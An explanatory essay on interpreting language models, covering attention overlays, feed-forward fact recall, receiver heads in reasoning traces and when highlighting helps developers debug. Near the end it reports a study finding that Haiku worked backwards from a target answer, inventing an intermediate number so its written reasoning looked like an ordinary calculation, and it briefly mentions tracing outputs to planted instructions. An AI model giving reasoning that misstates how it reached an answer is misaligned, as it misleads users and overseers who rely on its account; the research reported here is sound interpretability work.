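where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $m_i$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Each column of $W^{\text{in}}$ responds to a certain pattern in the vector, and the matching row of $W^{\text{out}}$ is what the layer adds when it finds that pattern. One row might add information about Texas when the vector indicates Dallas. The calculation uses only position $i$, so it produces no weights between tokens that an overlay could display.

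In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, complete prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Blocking the last position's attention to the name across several neighbouring middle or upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers cut that probability by 35% to 45%. Information about what the prompt asks for apparently reaches the last position before information about the name does.

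"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" also examined the vector at the last token of a subject's name. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words it most strongly suggested were related to the subject. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early feed-forward layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off the attention parts of the same layers reduced it by less than 30%. Dark highlighting on "Music" in "Beats Music" could therefore correctly show where an attention head read, but leave out that the feed-forward layers had put much of the useful information there.

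The heads did more than copy. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer already ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer. It ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name. Part of the knowledge seems to be in the heads' own matrices, because in 30% of these cases Geva and colleagues found a head whose matrices linked the subject directly to the answer. Reading intermediate vectors this way is only approximate, especially in early layers, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap between 1,000th and first.

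*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarises a similar finding for athletes. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers turn the name into information about the person's sport, and later heads extract the sport. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt often make many answers of the right kind more likely without favouring the correct one, much like the "say a capital" features in the Dallas graph.

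Models may differ in where they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding noise to the subject of a sentence, then restoring one part of the model at a time to its original state. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers helped a lot. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. But restoring everything except those attention layers hardly reduced the benefit, which seems to contradict the first result. In a third test, which switched off five layers at a time, attention again had the larger effect. The results evidently depend on the test as well as the model.

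A dark patch on "Dallas" can make the word look like the source of the answer when it is only a cue. If the model had answered "Houston", the overlay might look the same. It wouldn't show whether the model had the wrong state in its vectors, had the right state but recalled the wrong capital, or had followed a faulty shortcut.

Shading helps even less to explain why a model answered at all. Lindsey and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin", and found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. In another case, the model seems to have made up an answer about a researcher's papers because it recognised the researcher's name. This happened partly because the "can't answer" features were inactive, which shading on the name cannot show.

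### Clicking back through written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the car example, a model might write "The question is about Ben. Ben's car is blue." and then answer "Blue". If the reader clicks the answer, the darkest token may be "blue" in the model's reasoning. The reader then has to click that token to get back to the prompt. In a long answer this can take many clicks, with several plausible tokens to choose from each time. If the interface hides the reasoning, the first click leads to text the reader can't see.

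Ablation has a similar complication. Removing "blue" from the prompt but keeping the reasoning will hardly lower the probability of "Blue", because the colour still appears in the reasoning. If the model has to write its reasoning again without "blue" in the prompt, the new reasoning will contain the right colour only by chance. The first test measures the prompt token's direct effect on the answer, while the second also includes its effect through the reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test on a model's thoughts measured direct effects, since the model didn't write its reasoning again.

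*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of effect for whole sentences and compared them with attention. The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

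Their attention measure starts by averaging each head's weights between every pair of sentences. Next, it calculates how much attention each sentence receives from later sentences at least four places away. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the concentrated ones receiver heads and find them with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest:

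$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}\right)^4$$

Here $r_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over all $n$ sentences. If nine sentences receive 0.01 each and the tenth receives 0.10, the kurtosis is 8.1. If five receive 0.01 each and the other five receive 0.03, the kurtosis is 1.

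The same heads tended to have high kurtosis on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, but their average correlation of 0.60 was only somewhat higher than the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Switching off receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off random heads, which is better evidence that receiver heads matter.

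To measure a sentence's total effect, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They kept only those continuations from the earlier point whose next sentence had a different meaning, then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ its replacement. $A'$ and $A$ are the answers that follow the replacement and the original, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their distributions differ. A sentence scores high if replacing it leads to different answers.

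For direct effects, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The three methods agreed only modestly:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 |
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Masking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

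Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between masking and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. The correlations reasonably support the methods, but a correlation of 0.22 is too low to assume that the sentence with the most attention had the most effect. The researchers also acknowledge that a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and that blocking attention puts the model in an unnatural situation.

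The methods agree more closely on types of sentence. Sentences that plan, express doubt or backtrack had large effects on the final answer and received a lot of attention from receiver heads. Sentences that carry out calculations scored low on both measures.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, giving 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and it eventually reached the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 didn't reveal this effect, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

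The attention measures showed other parts of the reasoning. Receiver heads focused on sentences that started a calculation or stated a result. Masking linked sentence 12, which set up a recheck of the answer 20, to sentence 43, which identified the conflict with 19, and to sentence 66, which explained the mistake. An overlay for the final "19" would probably highlight the most recent statement of that number and barely highlight sentence 13.

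Even a complete trail through the written reasoning can be misleading, because models don't always reach an answer the way they describe. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate number that would lead to it. The sentences alone would look like an ordinary calculation. If the target had come from the user's message, clicking the invented number might reveal attention to the target and so warn the reader.

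### When a partial explanation is enough

Researchers learn from attribution graphs even though those are also partial, and an overlay can likewise help show where information came from. Suppose a long chat contains an old email that says Ben has a green car and a newer one that says it is blue, and the model answers "Green". If the overlay shades the old email, the developer has a likely source for the error without knowing anything about the feed-forward layers. The developer can test this by deleting that email and running the model again. If the answer changes to "Blue", the developer can fix the problem by removing outdated messages or labelling them with dates.

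The same approach can help when a model confuses two people with the same name or takes a number from the wrong row of a table. It can also help find hostile text, as *AttnTrace*, a 2025 method, does by tracing outputs back to planted instructions and false information. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment with HotpotQA, keeping only the passages with the highest learned attention scores improved the model's answers. Neither study used a plain average over all heads, so they support careful use of attention more than they support the simplest overlay.

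Highlighting is less useful when the model attends to the right text but gets the answer wrong. In Tenney and colleagues' calculation example, the highlights, which came from gradients rather than attention weights, concentrated on the correct numbers, but the result was wrong. A developer could at least stop looking for a missing passage and start checking the calculation.

With a reasoning model, which token the developer clicks also matters. If the model wrote "green" six times in its reasoning before it answered, the last five may only be repeats of the first, so the first is the best place to start looking for the old email.
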